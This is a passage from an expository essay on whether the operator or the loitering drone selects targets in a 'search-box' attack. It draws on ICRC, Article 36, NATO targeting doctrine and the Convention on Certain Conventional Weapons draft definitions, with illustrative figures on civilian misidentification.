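| BONUS and SMArt 155 | A spot where vehicles are thought to be | The ground under each falling submunition | The time it takes to fall |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | A ship at an estimated position | Everywhere the ship could have reached | Limited by fuel |
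| HARM | A radar, or a place where one may switch on | What its sensor can pick up in flight | The rest of its flight |
| Harpy | A type of radar, an area and a time | The designated area | The programmed time |
| LOCAAS | A type of target and an area | About 160 square km | Limited by fuel |
| Search-box drone | A type of vehicle, an area and a time | 20 square km | Up to 30 minutes |

Work took his figures for the CBU-105 from Wikipedia, and they are rough and slightly inconsistent. He gives an ideal area of 1,500 by 500 feet, which is about 17 acres, but says that a release from higher up extends it to 15 acres. On either figure, the box in the worked example is around 300 times larger.

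### How far the precedents reach

The obvious objection is that most of these weapons searched small areas for seconds or minutes, or looked for things that civilians seldom own. The scene beneath a skeet has no time to change. CAPTOR, an American mine that released a torpedo when it heard a submarine, lay in deep water where, as Work observes, there was nothing civilian to hit. Few civilian objects emit signals like those of an anti-aircraft battery's radar. But a drone with half an hour to search near a road junction for armoured vehicles, using their shape and heat, could encounter lorries, tractors, diggers and perhaps a school bus.

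Defenders can reply that none of this changes who chose the targets. If the aircrew selected the targets when the skeets covered 0.07 square kilometres, it is hard to say how large the area would have to be before they no longer did. Lookalikes make mistakes more likely, but people can still be the ones choosing when their choices often go wrong. The Navy fielded the anti-ship Tomahawk even though it, too, searched a huge area where merchant ships would show up on radar.

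The reply is right that no particular number of square kilometres marks the limit. But the CBU-105 differs from the expected-area box in more than size, because the aircrew who drop it know of a group of vehicles underneath, while the operator at the road junction doesn't know of any. Enlarging the skeets' footprint would turn the first case into the second only if the footprint grew so much that the crew no longer knew which vehicles it contained.

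Work doesn't support the reply either. He classes both the anti-ship Tomahawk and LOCAAS as autonomous, and says that a human activates an autonomous weapon, which selects its target. The Tomahawk is the more surprising example because the crew did have a particular ship in mind. Its case resembles a known-group box whose target has had time to move, and Work evidently considered that enough uncertainty to say that the missile selects the target.

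LOCAAS is the closest American precedent for the expected-area box because it would have searched for vehicles on land, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Tests succeeded, but according to Work the department's leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew larger or longer. A data link would have let an operator step in, but it would have added cost and a signal that an enemy could attack. The argument from precedent is therefore weakest for the kind of search in the worked example. The leaders were worried about errors rather than about who selected the target, but their decision not to buy LOCAAS means that the armed forces can't have grown used to it.

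Work defends a different claim, that a person's judgment can be good enough even when the weapon selects the target. His sixth proposed principle is that the standard of appropriate human judgment is met if the weapon's selection is tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Another is that nobody can transfer responsibility for the use of force to a machine. Someone could accept both principles and still say that the drone selected the vehicle.

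He also argues that requiring a person to approve each skeet's target would be impractical. Forty skeets strike within seconds of release, so the air force would need 40 operators to watch them. That is a good reason not to require individual approval for skeets, but a single drone that searches for half an hour would need only one operator. In the worked example, the broken radio link is what prevents the operator from approving the target.

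Work also points out that nobody demands such supervision of unguided weapons, though their users controlled little of what they hit in the Second World War. By his figures, half the American bombs dropped over Germany landed more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from the aiming point. Nobody thinks that a bomb that missed a factory selected the house it hit, and one could argue that a drone doesn't select the tank it hits either. But the drone passes over a barn and dives on a tank because of what its sensors detect, whereas the bomb would have fallen on the same spot whatever stood there. The drone is sorting the things in the box, which may not amount to deciding but is much closer to selecting than falling is.

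### Choices made before launch

Defenders of the operator also say that a debate about the last seconds of an attack leaves out most of the human choices. AIV separates a narrow loop, in which the weapon finds and hits something, from a wider loop, which includes everything people decide beforehand. Once a Harpy is searching, people are outside the narrow loop, but they have already set the objective, picked the weapon and weighed the danger to civilians. In AIV's view, the final decision to use force now comes earlier, when somebody chooses to deploy and activate the weapon.

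Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, shows how much happens in that wider loop. Merel Ekelhof, a legal researcher, studied NATO's targeting doctrine, attended courses and exercises, and spoke to more than fifty military practitioners. The process she describes has six phases:

1. The commander turns political aims into military tasks.
2. Staff study possible targets, check the intelligence on them and rank them.
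3. Staff match a weapon to each target and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander approves targets and assigns them to units.
5. The unit plans its mission in detail and carries it out.
6. Staff assess the results, which feed into the next round.

No one fires a weapon until the fifth phase of the targeting process. By then, intelligence officers, lawyers and planners may have spent months on a target, and Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting. She concludes that target selection runs through several phases and need not be directly connected to the use of a weapon. If so, a headquarters may have selected the vehicle, rather than the drone or its operator.

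This fits how people already think about pilots, since the last person to handle a weapon isn't always the one who selected its target. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post in which Ekelhof examines the operator's role, describes an F-16 pilot sent to drop satellite-guided bombs on a military compound. The pilot releases the bombs, but the compound was already the target when the pilot got the mission.

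In Ekelhof's account, selection begins before the first phase, when NATO's governing council approves "target sets", which are kinds of target such as ground forces or air defences. In NATO's usage, then, approving a kind of target is already part of selecting, which gives some support to the view that an operator can select targets by description.

It is only a part, though. Ekelhof calls the target sets very broad, and in the second phase staff work from them towards particular targets they can investigate. Even a target on NATO's master list isn't yet selected for engagement, because staff still have to clear it against the rules of engagement and international law. The six tanks in the known-group box could go through all of this, at least in a hurried form. The vehicle that happens to drive past the junction can't, because staff can study the junction but can't check the intelligence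 on a vehicle they don't know about.

Ekelhof herself acknowledges that targets can take months to prepare, and that a force that starts a war with few of them might run out within days or weeks. Targeting could then become like "Whac-A-Mole", the arcade game in which players hit whatever pops up. The expected-area box fits that description fairly well.

Once a mission is under way, NATO's procedure is to find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In a crewed aircraft, people can take part in each step. On a search-box mission without a radio link, the drone's software performs every step from "find" to "engage", however well the six preceding phases were carried out.

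Opponents want more than good planning. In its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which wants limits on such weapons, says a commander should have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" when starting a specific attack. An operator who can't see inside the box doesn't have that. AIV answers that people have used weapons without perfect, up-to-date knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult. That is true, and it makes the demand look too strict as a general rule for warfare, although catapult crews usually knew which wall they were aiming at.

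*Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, makes a narrower objection. It describes attacks in which planners do not specify the times and places at which force will be applied, and sensors and stored profiles carry out the human decision to attack. Article 36 accepts that there is a human decision, but objects that it leaves open which vehicle the drone will hit and when. More planning would not meet this objection unless it settled both points.

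The Dutch advisers have since partly moved away from their earlier position. AIV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022) replaces the talk of loops, which it says had not proved helpful, with a five-level scale. At the fifth level, a weapon selects targets and attacks based on goals that people set during planning or activation, with no further human involvement. That is very close to the search-box drone without a link. AIV now says that people have no control over such a weapon and that using one is incompatible with the law.

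Yet the same report lists the Harpy as semi-autonomous because such weapons can't change their programmed criteria or start using lethal force without human intervention. The Harpy also selects targets according to goals set beforehand, so it appears to fit both categories. It isn't clear whether the advisers meant "human intervention" to include the launch. If they did, the argument from the wider loop still holds for weapons with fixed rules. If they didn't, the Harpy belongs on the fifth level and they have given up the argument.

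The wider targeting process may not show that the operator selects the targets. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that forces may lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they follow steps like NATO's and people still decide when and how to use them. That could be correct even if the machine selects the target, because people can plan an attack carefully without picking what the drone hits.

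### What a kill box lets a pilot do

The kill box, an area on the map in which American forces may fire without asking again, looks like an official version of the search box. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the idea to planners in South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s, who wanted to coordinate attacks by aircraft, helicopters and artillery. According to *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008), the boxes in the 1991 Gulf War were about 30 nautical miles on each side, or roughly 3,000 square kilometres. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners gained the option of dividing them into nine smaller squares, each still about 17 times the size of the box in the worked example.

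The first joint manual, from 2005, introduced two types of kill box. In a blue kill box, aircraft may attack targets on the ground without further coordination with the headquarters that set up the box. In a purple one, artillery and other ground-based weapons may also fire, usually with altitude limits that keep shells and aircraft apart.

Defenders of the operator can point out that armies treat it as routine for a headquarters to mark an area and tell its forces to attack the enemy inside it. The headquarters is choosing targets by description on a very large scale. Work even calls the area that a weapon like LOCAAS searches a "kill box."

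The manual's kill box, however, establishes who may fire without specifying what they should fire at. Fillman and DeFore say its purpose is to show that different parts of the force have already coordinated, so that crews can attack quickly with less risk of hitting their own side. In the Gulf War, American aircraft known as "killer scouts" supplied target information to other aircraft in the box, which would have been unnecessary if drawing the box had selected the targets.

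Shooters must also still identify what they attack. Fandom's *Kill box*, a wiki article that draws on the 2005 manual, says that setting up the box automatically authorises crews to engage, but that they must still follow the commander's target priorities, positively identify the target, assess the likely collateral damage and obey the rules of engagement. A wiki is weak evidence for doctrine, but the current manual, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution, and the two published histories don't discuss identification. The rule is unlikely to have disappeared, because pilots who could bomb anything in 3,000 square kilometres without identifying it would be likely to hit friendly forces.

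A pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft often can't see it and relies on instruments, as the Dutch advisers noted in 2015. A defender could argue from this that positive identification doesn't require a human eye, and that a good target profile might be enough in a kill box too. But the pilot reads the instrument data on one particular aircraft before deciding whether to fire, whereas in the search box nobody reads the drone's data before it dives. Kill-box doctrine therefore supports the operator's power to set limits in advance, but it counts against the idea that setting them is enough to select a target.

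### Known tanks and an empty road

The case for the operator is strongest for the known-group box, especially if a scout watches the tanks until activation and the operator keeps the box tight around them. Someone picked out six real tanks, staff could check them against the intelligence and the rules, and the drone chooses one of the six much as a skeet from a CBU-105 would. If the operator selected nothing because the drone settled on the third tank rather than the fourth, then no crew that dropped a CBU-105 selected anything either.

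For the expected-area box, the precedents and the staff work offer much less support, and the case rests almost entirely on the argument that an operator can select targets by description. That argument sets no limit on the size of the area or the length of the search. If fixing a place, a time and a type of target is enough, then an operator who sends drones to hunt armoured vehicles across a whole country for a year has selected every vehicle the drones hit. A defender can accept this and say that the operator selected the targets recklessly. But then knowing that the operator selected them does very little to settle whether anyone should have launched the drones.

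## The case that the machine selects the targets

People who think the machine selects the targets can still accept the Dutch advisers' claim that the weapon makes no decisions. The ICRC nearly agrees with that claim, since it holds that a person always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. It still counts the search-box drone as an autonomous weapon because it treats deciding to attack and selecting the target as different acts, and the operator who draws the box has only decided to attack.

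The ICRC set out its current definition of an autonomous weapon in an October 2025 paper, reissued in March 2026. Under this definition, a person activates the weapon, and sensor readings that match a generalized target profile then trigger the strike. The user therefore can't determine in advance what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where. The weapon may be crude and need not use AI.

In the worked example, the operator knows that any strike will happen within an area of 20 square kilometres and a period of 30 minutes, and that it will hit something that looks to the sensor like an armoured vehicle. But the operator doesn't know which vehicle that will be, who will be in it or what will be next to it. The ICRC contrasts this with weapons whose users choose to apply force to a specific target at a specific time and location.

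On this view, a search box limits where and when an autonomous weapon can strike but doesn't select its targets. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) uses "envelope" for the area and period within which a weapon senses, analyses and strikes without human involvement. The envelope excludes everything outside it but leaves the weapon to select among the objects inside.

The machine still selects the targets if a human plays only a token role after activation. The ICRC's March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* counts an input as "human intervention" only if it materially affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. If the drone had a working radio link and required its operator to press "continue" every five minutes, without showing what it had found, it would presumably still be autonomous.

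### Swapping one tank for another

Suppose that, after the operator has finished acting, a different object takes the place of the one the weapon is about to hit. On this argument, if the weapon hits the replacement and has worked as designed, the operator's act did not pick out the object it hit.

Take a missile first. The operator marks a tank on the screen, the missile locks on, and the tank drives behind a barn. A second, identical tank drives out from the other side. If the missile hits the second tank, its tracker has failed, because the operator chose the first one. (The first tank might have been an inflatable decoy all along. Then the operator chose badly, but still chose that object.)

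If the same thing happens in front of the search-box drone, the drone dives on the second tank and is working as designed. The operator's instructions fit both tanks equally well, and they would have been the same if a tractor with a tank-like heat signature had come out from behind the barn.

The test needs a second step, because a bomb sent to fixed coordinates would also hit a replacement. If one truck leaves and another parks in the same place, the bomb destroys the second truck, yet nobody thinks the bomb selected it. The second step is to remove the object without replacing it. The bomb still falls on the same spot, but the drone flies on and looks for something else. So the drone's sensor readings, rather than the operator's act, determine which object it hits.

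Article 36 makes the same distinction between applying force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what". A gunner judges that a target is at a certain place at a certain time and fires at that place. A commander who uses a sensor-triggered weapon encodes the target as a pattern of sensor data, and the weapon strikes wherever and whenever it detects that pattern.

The known-group box gives a mixed result. If one of the six tanks takes the place of another, the operator's act doesn't determine which of them the drone hits, but it still hits a member of the group that somebody chose. If a troop carrier from another unit takes the tank's place, the drone hits that too, as designed. The drone's instructions therefore don't pick out the group. Instead, the situation around the drone can limit it to those six tanks, for example when a scout watches them until activation and no other armour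 is nearby.

Taken strictly, this argument also applies to an anti-ship missile, which would hit a different ship if one had strayed into the area its seeker searches. One can still say that the crew selected the ship if only likely swaps count, because the crew aims and times the shot to make this swap unlikely. By that standard, an operator who draws a tight box around a known group might also have selected at least the group.

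The expected-area box does worst because the operator has no particular vehicle in mind to swap for another. The instructions are the same whether the road stays empty or is used by one carrier or a column of thirty.

Those who think the operator selects the targets can fairly reply that if the operator chose "whatever armoured vehicle turns up", swapping the vehicles doesn't change that choice. The test works only if selecting a target means picking out a particular thing, which is what the two sides disagree about. SIPRI (2023), a Stockholm research institute, describes a similar dispute among lawyers over whether a whole class of targets can be the "specific military objective" that the law requires.

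The tractor strike is harder to explain this way, for the same reason as the Dutch advisers' school bus. Defenders can say the drone misapplied the operator's description, but that means applying it was the drone's job. The ICRC and its allies consider that job to be target selection.

### Chosen targets and classes of target

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (CNAS, 2015), Scharre and Horowitz reach the same conclusion about the expected-area box by looking at how crews use weapons. Their first example is the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War. A submarine crew fired the Wren at an enemy ship they had already found. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards propeller noise. Crews didn't fire it into the open ocean to search for ships, because that would have wasted a torpedo.

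Unlike a homing missile, a loitering munition can stay in the air long enough, and cover enough ground, to find something its users didn't know was there, though its sensor and software may be no more advanced. Its users launch it with a class of targets in mind, such as radars or tanks, but no particular target. Scharre and Horowitz therefore call a weapon autonomous if its purpose is to choose and attack targets that no person has specifically decided to attack.

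This definition doesn't use the word "decision" for anything the weapon does. Scharre and Horowitz say the word could raise murky questions about machine intelligence and free will. They suggest that "self-targeted" and "human-targeted" might be clearer names for the two kinds of weapon. A year later, CNAS (2016) described future autonomous weapons that humans would program and launch, and that would then be free to select their own targets over a wide area.

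Scharre and Horowitz go too far, though, in saying that a homing weapon is useless unless its user knows the specific target. They say that HARM, the American anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, too short a time to search a wide area. But according to Robert Work, aircrew can fire it towards a place where they expect a radar to switch on. The short flight makes it likely, but not certain, that the crew has a specific target in mind.

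According to Scharre and Horowitz, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch uses essentially the same "select and engage" definition, but calls the automatic defences that many countries already use "precursors" of the weapons it wants banned. The ICRC, by contrast, says that autonomous weapons are already in use, including these defences.

A bigger disagreement is over groups of targets. Scharre and Horowitz accept, as the Pentagon does, that a person can select a group of tanks and leave a weapon to divide them up. Their definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is very close to that of the Pentagon, where Horowitz later worked. The ICRC counts sensor-fuzed weapons as autonomous even though their users usually know which group they are attacking. The table applies both definitions to five cases. The entries for the two boxes are inferences, since neither source discusses the worked example.

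| Does the weapon select the target? | ICRC | Scharre and Horowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Missile locked on to a tank that a person marked | No | No |
| Sensor-fuzed weapon dropped on a known column of tanks | Yes | No, a person chose the column |
| Landmine | Yes | Normally left out of the discussion |
| Known-group box | Yes | Not if the drone can reach only the chosen group |
| Expected-area box | Yes | Yes |

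Article 36 agrees with the ICRC about mines and sensor-fuzed weapons, and it declines to separate "automatic" weapons from "autonomous" ones. It cares less about whether to say that the machine "selects" than about the gap between what a user wants to hit and what matches the weapon's target profile. If a weapon homes in on the heat of vehicle engines and a commander wants to hit enemy armour, every civilian car in the area also matches. A narrower profile would spare more cars but miss more tanks. Article 36 thinks commanders need to understand this gap before they can judge what an attack is likely to do.

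### Whether choosing the category is part of selecting

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, raises a more serious difficulty for this side. Sari observes that "selecting a target" has no agreed meaning. It might cover both the operator's choice of a category and the weapon's discovery of something in that category, in which case the two share the work. If it covers only the weapon's discovery, the machine does all the selecting, but only because the definition excludes what the human contributed.

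Sari prefers the first reading. Like Ekelhof, he treats selection in military doctrine as a process that narrows a large pool of candidates in many stages. With a Harpy or a search-box drone, people do the early narrowing and the weapon does the rest. Sari would focus on this division of labour instead of the word "select".

That is probably the most accurate description of the process, and it somewhat weakens the claim that the operator selects nothing. But while people narrow the targets to six real tanks in the known-group box, they narrow them only to a type of vehicle on a stretch of road in the expected-area box. The drone then narrows that to one actual vehicle. Sari himself says that a weapon which searches an area and matches what it finds against a profile performs genuine selection functions.

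The ICRC hasn't always used "select" consistently either, as Sari shows. In 2014 it listed acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking as separate steps. In 2015 it folded searching, detecting, identifying and tracking into "select". Ten years later, in talks on a draft definition, it proposed listing "identify" separately again. These changes could matter for a weapon that finds targets and then waits for a person to choose among them, but not for the jammed drone, which carries out all these steps alone.

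The draft comes from a group of government experts who meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. As Sari reports it, the version of 5 June 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operating it. It adds two clarifications that bear directly on search boxes:

- A weapon can still be autonomous if a human has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics.
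- A weapon is not autonomous if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

The first clarification covers the operator who loads a profile and draws a box around an empty junction. Those steps determine a set of potential targets, so the drone is still autonomous. The second accepts the choice of a specific group, so the operator of the known-group box can claim to have selected the targets. On groups, the draft is therefore closer to Scharre and Horowitz, and to the Pentagon, than to the ICRC. It is only a draft, but it suggests that support for treating the expected-area box as machine selection extends well beyond campaigners.

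### Mines and sensor-fuzed munitions

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon includes landmines, even though some people associate the term with advanced robots. The ICRC accepts this and calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Its list also includes sensor-fuzed munitions, some loitering munitions, ships' guns that automatically shoot down missiles, and systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets.

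Mines behave like the drone in the substitution test. If a loaded farm trailer rolls over an anti-vehicle mine in place of a tank, the mine explodes as designed. Article 36 describes the spring inside a mine as a simple target profile. In its example, an anti-personnel mine reacts to anything that presses down with more than 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine to anything that presses down with more than 150 kg. The spring does the same job as the drone's image-recognition software, but much more crudely.

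Sari disagrees, arguing that selecting involves a choice between alternatives, whereas a mine typically applies no discriminating criteria and reacts to whatever sets it off. But a spring that only gives way under 150 kg or more applies a criterion. The drone in the worked example doesn't compare vehicles with one another either, since it dives on the first match. If selecting required comparing candidates, neither that drone nor a Harpy that attacks the first matching radar it detects would select anything. The mine and the drone seem to differ only in degree.

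Scharre and Horowitz have a better reason to treat mines differently. A mine stays where it is, so whoever laid it usually knows where it will explode, even without knowing what will set it off. They make an exception for sea mines that release a torpedo, as the American CAPTOR did. Because the torpedo chases a target that nobody has chosen, they consider the mine to be in effect selecting targets on its own. By that reasoning, the drone is much less like an ordinary mine than the ICRC's list suggests, because it can strike anywhere in 20 square kilometres.

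The ICRC uses the comparison with mines as a warning. It says that armed forces used mines with far fewer restrictions than most other autonomous weapons, that the humanitarian consequences were unacceptable, and that states eventually responded by banning anti-personnel mines. If a weapon as simple as a mine can do that much harm because nobody chooses its victims, simplicity is a poor reason to leave a weapon out of the definition.

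The ICRC's definition still excludes a missile that locks on to a target a person has already defined, however sophisticated its guidance. It includes a sensor-fuzed munition, because the munition's sensors determine which vehicle in a column it hits. This distinction is consistent as long as "target" means an individual object, but it is harder to apply to missiles that lock on only after launch. If a crew fires one at a particular ship, the target seems pre-defined, but the seeker may find another ship first. The definition doesn't settle whether such a missile is autonomous. According to Sari, some delegations complained in 2026 that the expert group's draft at the time might cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles.

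### A category with acceptable weapons in it

The ICRC's definition is also so broad that it puts a system that shoots down rockets above an empty field in the same category as a drone hunting for vehicles near a village. People therefore can't use the label to decide which weapons are acceptable. Scharre and Horowitz argue that a definition covering "wide swathes of existing weapons" is almost certainly wrong, because it misses what is new about future ones. They also worry that rules based on it could ban weapons that armies have used for decades without clear evidence of harm.

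Some governments have therefore wanted a much narrower category. Article 36 cites a German proposal that would cover only weapons that work without pre-defined goals, which in practice would mean weapons that write their own target profiles. The drone in the worked example would fall outside it, because people chose "armoured vehicle" as its target profile before launch. So would the Harpy and probably every loitering munition now in service. The talks would then be limited mostly to weapons that don't yet exist.

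The ICRC replies that a definition doesn't have to separate good weapons from bad ones. *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, its statement to the UN expert group, says the purpose is to distinguish autonomous weapons from those that humans control directly. The group could work out afterwards which ones are "of concern". Traffic law works in a similar way. The term "motor vehicle" covers both ambulances and getaway cars, and it is useful because it marks out what the traffic rules apply to, even though it doesn't settle which vehicles should be on the road.

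Moyes (2019), in *A structure for regulating ‘autonomy’ in weapons systems*, a paper for Article 36, starts with a broad category of weapons that use sensors and target profiles. He proposes prohibiting some of them and placing obligations on the users of the rest. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* notes with approval that the ICRC adopted a similar structure in 2021. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict all others, including by limiting the area and time of their use.

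Under such rules, the drone in the worked example would probably be restricted rather than banned, because its profile describes vehicles. But Moyes (2019) suggests that a profile may be unacceptable if machine learning produced it and commanders don't know what features trigger a strike. If the drone recognises tanks with a neural network that nobody can fully explain, it might be banned even though its operator carefully drew a small box.

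The reply answers the complaint about logic, but Article 36 acknowledges that some states are likely to resist a broad definition for fear that it will cover weapons they already own. The expert group's treaty works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In November 2026, the treaty's members gave the group two years to develop an instrument but did not commit to making it binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language. Governments have yet to finish the text that would determine whether a search-box drone counts as selecting its own targets under a new international agreement.

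## The case that the size, duration and contents of the box matter more than the label

Even if a treaty defined target selection, the definition alone would not be enough for an officer to decide whether to launch. In one hypothetical mission, a scout is watching six tanks beside a busy motorway, and the operator draws a box that covers both the tanks and the traffic. In another, the operator has seen no targets but draws a box over desert that civilians left months ago and enemy armour sometimes crosses. Only the first operator can fairly claim to have selected a group of targets, but the second drone is much less likely to hit civilians.

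People who take this view think it is more useful to ask whether a person could foresee, when the drone is activated, what it would strike. That depends on how large the box is, how long the search lasts, what the target profile describes and what else is in the box.

*Target Selection by Machines*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, partly supports this case. It focuses on which selection tasks people perform before launch, such as setting how confident a match must be. But both operators above could do all of those tasks equally well, and their missions would still differ in the traffic inside the box.

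The ICRC has worked out limits that do deal with the traffic, although it also cares a good deal about the label.

### The ICRC's limits and its reasons for them

In May 2021 the ICRC (2021) asked governments to adopt binding rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. It repeated the limits in its October 2025 paper. The table gives the ICRC's reasons and applies each limit to the worked example.

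| Limit | The ICRC's reason | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target: only objects that are military by nature | Their legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike | "Armoured vehicle" mostly fits, apart from armoured ambulances |
| Duration | Circumstances have less time to change | 30 minutes |
| Area | The user can know enough about it to anticipate the effects | 20 square kilometres |
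| Scale, including the number of strikes | More strikes raise the risk that a judgement made at launch no longer holds | One strike per drone |
| Situation: no civilians or civilian objects present | They could set off a strike, or be next to whatever does | Possible in an empty area, but not on a road in use |

The limit on target types addresses the risk that a weapon will strike civilian objects that resemble its targets, which can happen in a box of any size. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objects however they are being used, but a truck is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it for military action. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could easily set it off.

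This limit still lets the drone attack vehicles with people in them. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison, Goussac and colleagues, 2020) found that the ethical concerns appear greater when a weapon targets people or puts civilians at risk, and added that similar concerns could arise over crewed military vehicles. The ICRC published this report on human control jointly with SIPRI and lists it among the studies behind its recommendations. A tank is a military object by nature, but its crew may be trying to surrender. A rule about types of object doesn't help them, and the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people directly probably wouldn't either.

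The ICRC's wording has become firmer on two of the limits. In 2021 it listed the restriction to military objects and the exclusion of civilians as examples ("such as") of what governments might require. It now says that new rules must restrict targets to "only those that are military objectives by nature" and must confine the weapons to situations without civilians.

The ICRC has become more flexible on supervision. In its 2021 paper, it asked for rules to ensure that people can supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. In the later one, it asks for this "to the maximum extent feasible" and says that a weapon nobody can supervise must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. This might allow the jammed drone in the worked example, provided that it destroys itself when the 30 minutes are up. But if the user could have sent another weapon that lets a person intervene despite jamming,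 such as a drone on a fibre-optic cable, the ICRC thinks the law may require that choice.

A stricter treaty, agreed in 1907, required certain sea mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them. A drone built to that rule would stop looking for targets as soon as the link failed, which would defeat the purpose of the search box.

A small box is therefore not enough for the ICRC. Even if the operator limited the box to one farmyard and the search to one minute, the ICRC would want no civilians in the yard, a supervisor if feasible, and a weapon whose effects the user can understand, predict and explain. A drone that recognises tanks with a neural network might not meet the last condition, because the ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to have unpredictable effects.

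### How far the tanks could have gone

A box drawn around a sighting goes out of date quickly. If tanks can drive in any direction at 20 km/h, then after *t* hours they could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 20*t* kilometres and an area of π(20*t*)² square kilometres. In the known-group box, 20 minutes pass between sighting and activation, so the circle covers the 140 square kilometres mentioned earlier, seven times the area of the box. By the time the window closes, it covers about 870 square kilometres, or 44 times the area of the box.

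The circle's area grows with the square of the time, so halving the delay cuts the area to a quarter. If the tanks were in the middle of the box when the scout saw them, the nearest edge was 2 km away, so none of them could have left in the first six minutes.

Drawing a larger box wouldn't make up for an old sighting. The drone in the example covers 40 square kilometres an hour, so it would need three and a half hours to search 140 square kilometres, and the tanks could keep driving all that time. A fresher sighting would help much more. Extra drones would help too, but each one adds another possible strike for the operator to foresee.

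These figures are illustrative, and the circle is an upper limit. Tanks stick to roads, stop to refuel and hide under trees. If they averaged only 5 km/h, after 20 minutes they would be within an area of about 9 square kilometres, less than half that of the box. An operator who knew the unit and the ground could make a better estimate than either of these.

### How many matches would be civilian vehicles

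The traffic in the box matters at least as much as its size. Suppose that the drone's software flags 90 percent of the tanks it meets and 1 percent of the civilian vehicles, and that three civilian vehicles enter the box every minute. These numbers are invented for illustration and don't describe any real system. If the drone is equally likely to meet any vehicle that has been in the box, the expected flags are:

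| Case | Tanks | Civilian vehicles | Tank flags | Civilian flags | Civilian share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tank, busy road, 10 minutes | 1 | 30 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| One tank, busy road, 30 minutes | 1 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Six tanks, five civilian vehicles in all | 6 | 5 | 5.4 | 0.05 | About 1% |
| Six tanks, busy road, 30 minutes | 6 | 90 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 14% |
| No tank, busy road, 30 minutes | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0.9 | 100% |

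The software is equally good in every row. Only the mix of vehicles changes, and that moves the civilian share of flagged vehicles from about 1 percent to 100 percent. Even with six tanks in the box, one in seven flagged vehicles is civilian if the road is busy.

The last row shows the main danger of the expected-area box. If no tank turns up, every flag is false, and the drone has about a 60 percent chance of flagging at least one of the 90 civilian vehicles. The same can happen with a known-group box if the six tanks drive off before the search begins. The operator was counting on a share of 1 percent, but the armed drone is now inspecting only civilian traffic.

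The shares are calculated over all flags, but this drone strikes at its first flag and can't strike again. Suppose it circles over the junction and meets 90 cars and one tank in random order. It has about a 59 percent chance of hitting the tank, a 37 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle and a 4 percent chance of hitting nothing. If a commander sent ten such drones to ten such junctions, nearly four of them would hit civilian vehicles on average. Each drone already strikes only once, so a limit on strikes would have to cover the whole operation to prevent this.

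The result depends most on the assumption that the drone is equally likely to meet every vehicle. That is reasonable for a drone that circles a junction until a tank passes, but much less so for one that sweeps the whole box while a tank sits parked in it. If each car takes four minutes to cross, only about 12 are inside at any moment, and a single sweep would pass over roughly that many instead of 90. The civilian share would then be about 12 percent. It would be about the same for a 10-minute search, because a shorter sweep is just as likely to miss the tank as to miss any one of the cars. So a longer window doesn't necessarily raise the share of false matches, though it does give the scene more time to change.

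A smaller box doesn't always help either. If the operator shrinks the box to one square kilometre around the junction, most of the cars that crossed the large box will still drive through the small one. Shrinking it helps more with barns, wrecks and decoys, which the table leaves out. These don't move, so the number of false matches with them depends on how much ground the drone searches.

Real recognition data would change these results a great deal. If the software flagged only 0.1 percent of civilian vehicles, the share in the 30-minute case would fall from 50 to 9 percent. If it flagged 5 percent, the share would rise to 83 percent. An average rate can also hide differences between types of vehicle. If the software almost never flagged a saloon car but flagged one tractor in five, an operator would need to know whether it was harvest time. The 60 percent figure also assumes that each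 mistake is independent, but software tends to repeat its mistakes on similar vehicles, so it might mistake all the tractors in an identical column for tanks, or none of them. The ICRC adds that the time of day, the weather and enemy countermeasures may all affect how well the sensors and software perform.

On the ICRC's reading of the law, sending an autonomous weapon after military vehicles is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. An operator with the figures in the table would expect about one civilian vehicle to be flagged in every 30-minute search of the busy road, which would be a reason not to launch. Because foresight helps only if people act on it, the view also requires somebody to judge whether the foreseeable strikes are acceptable.

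### What governments agreed in 2026

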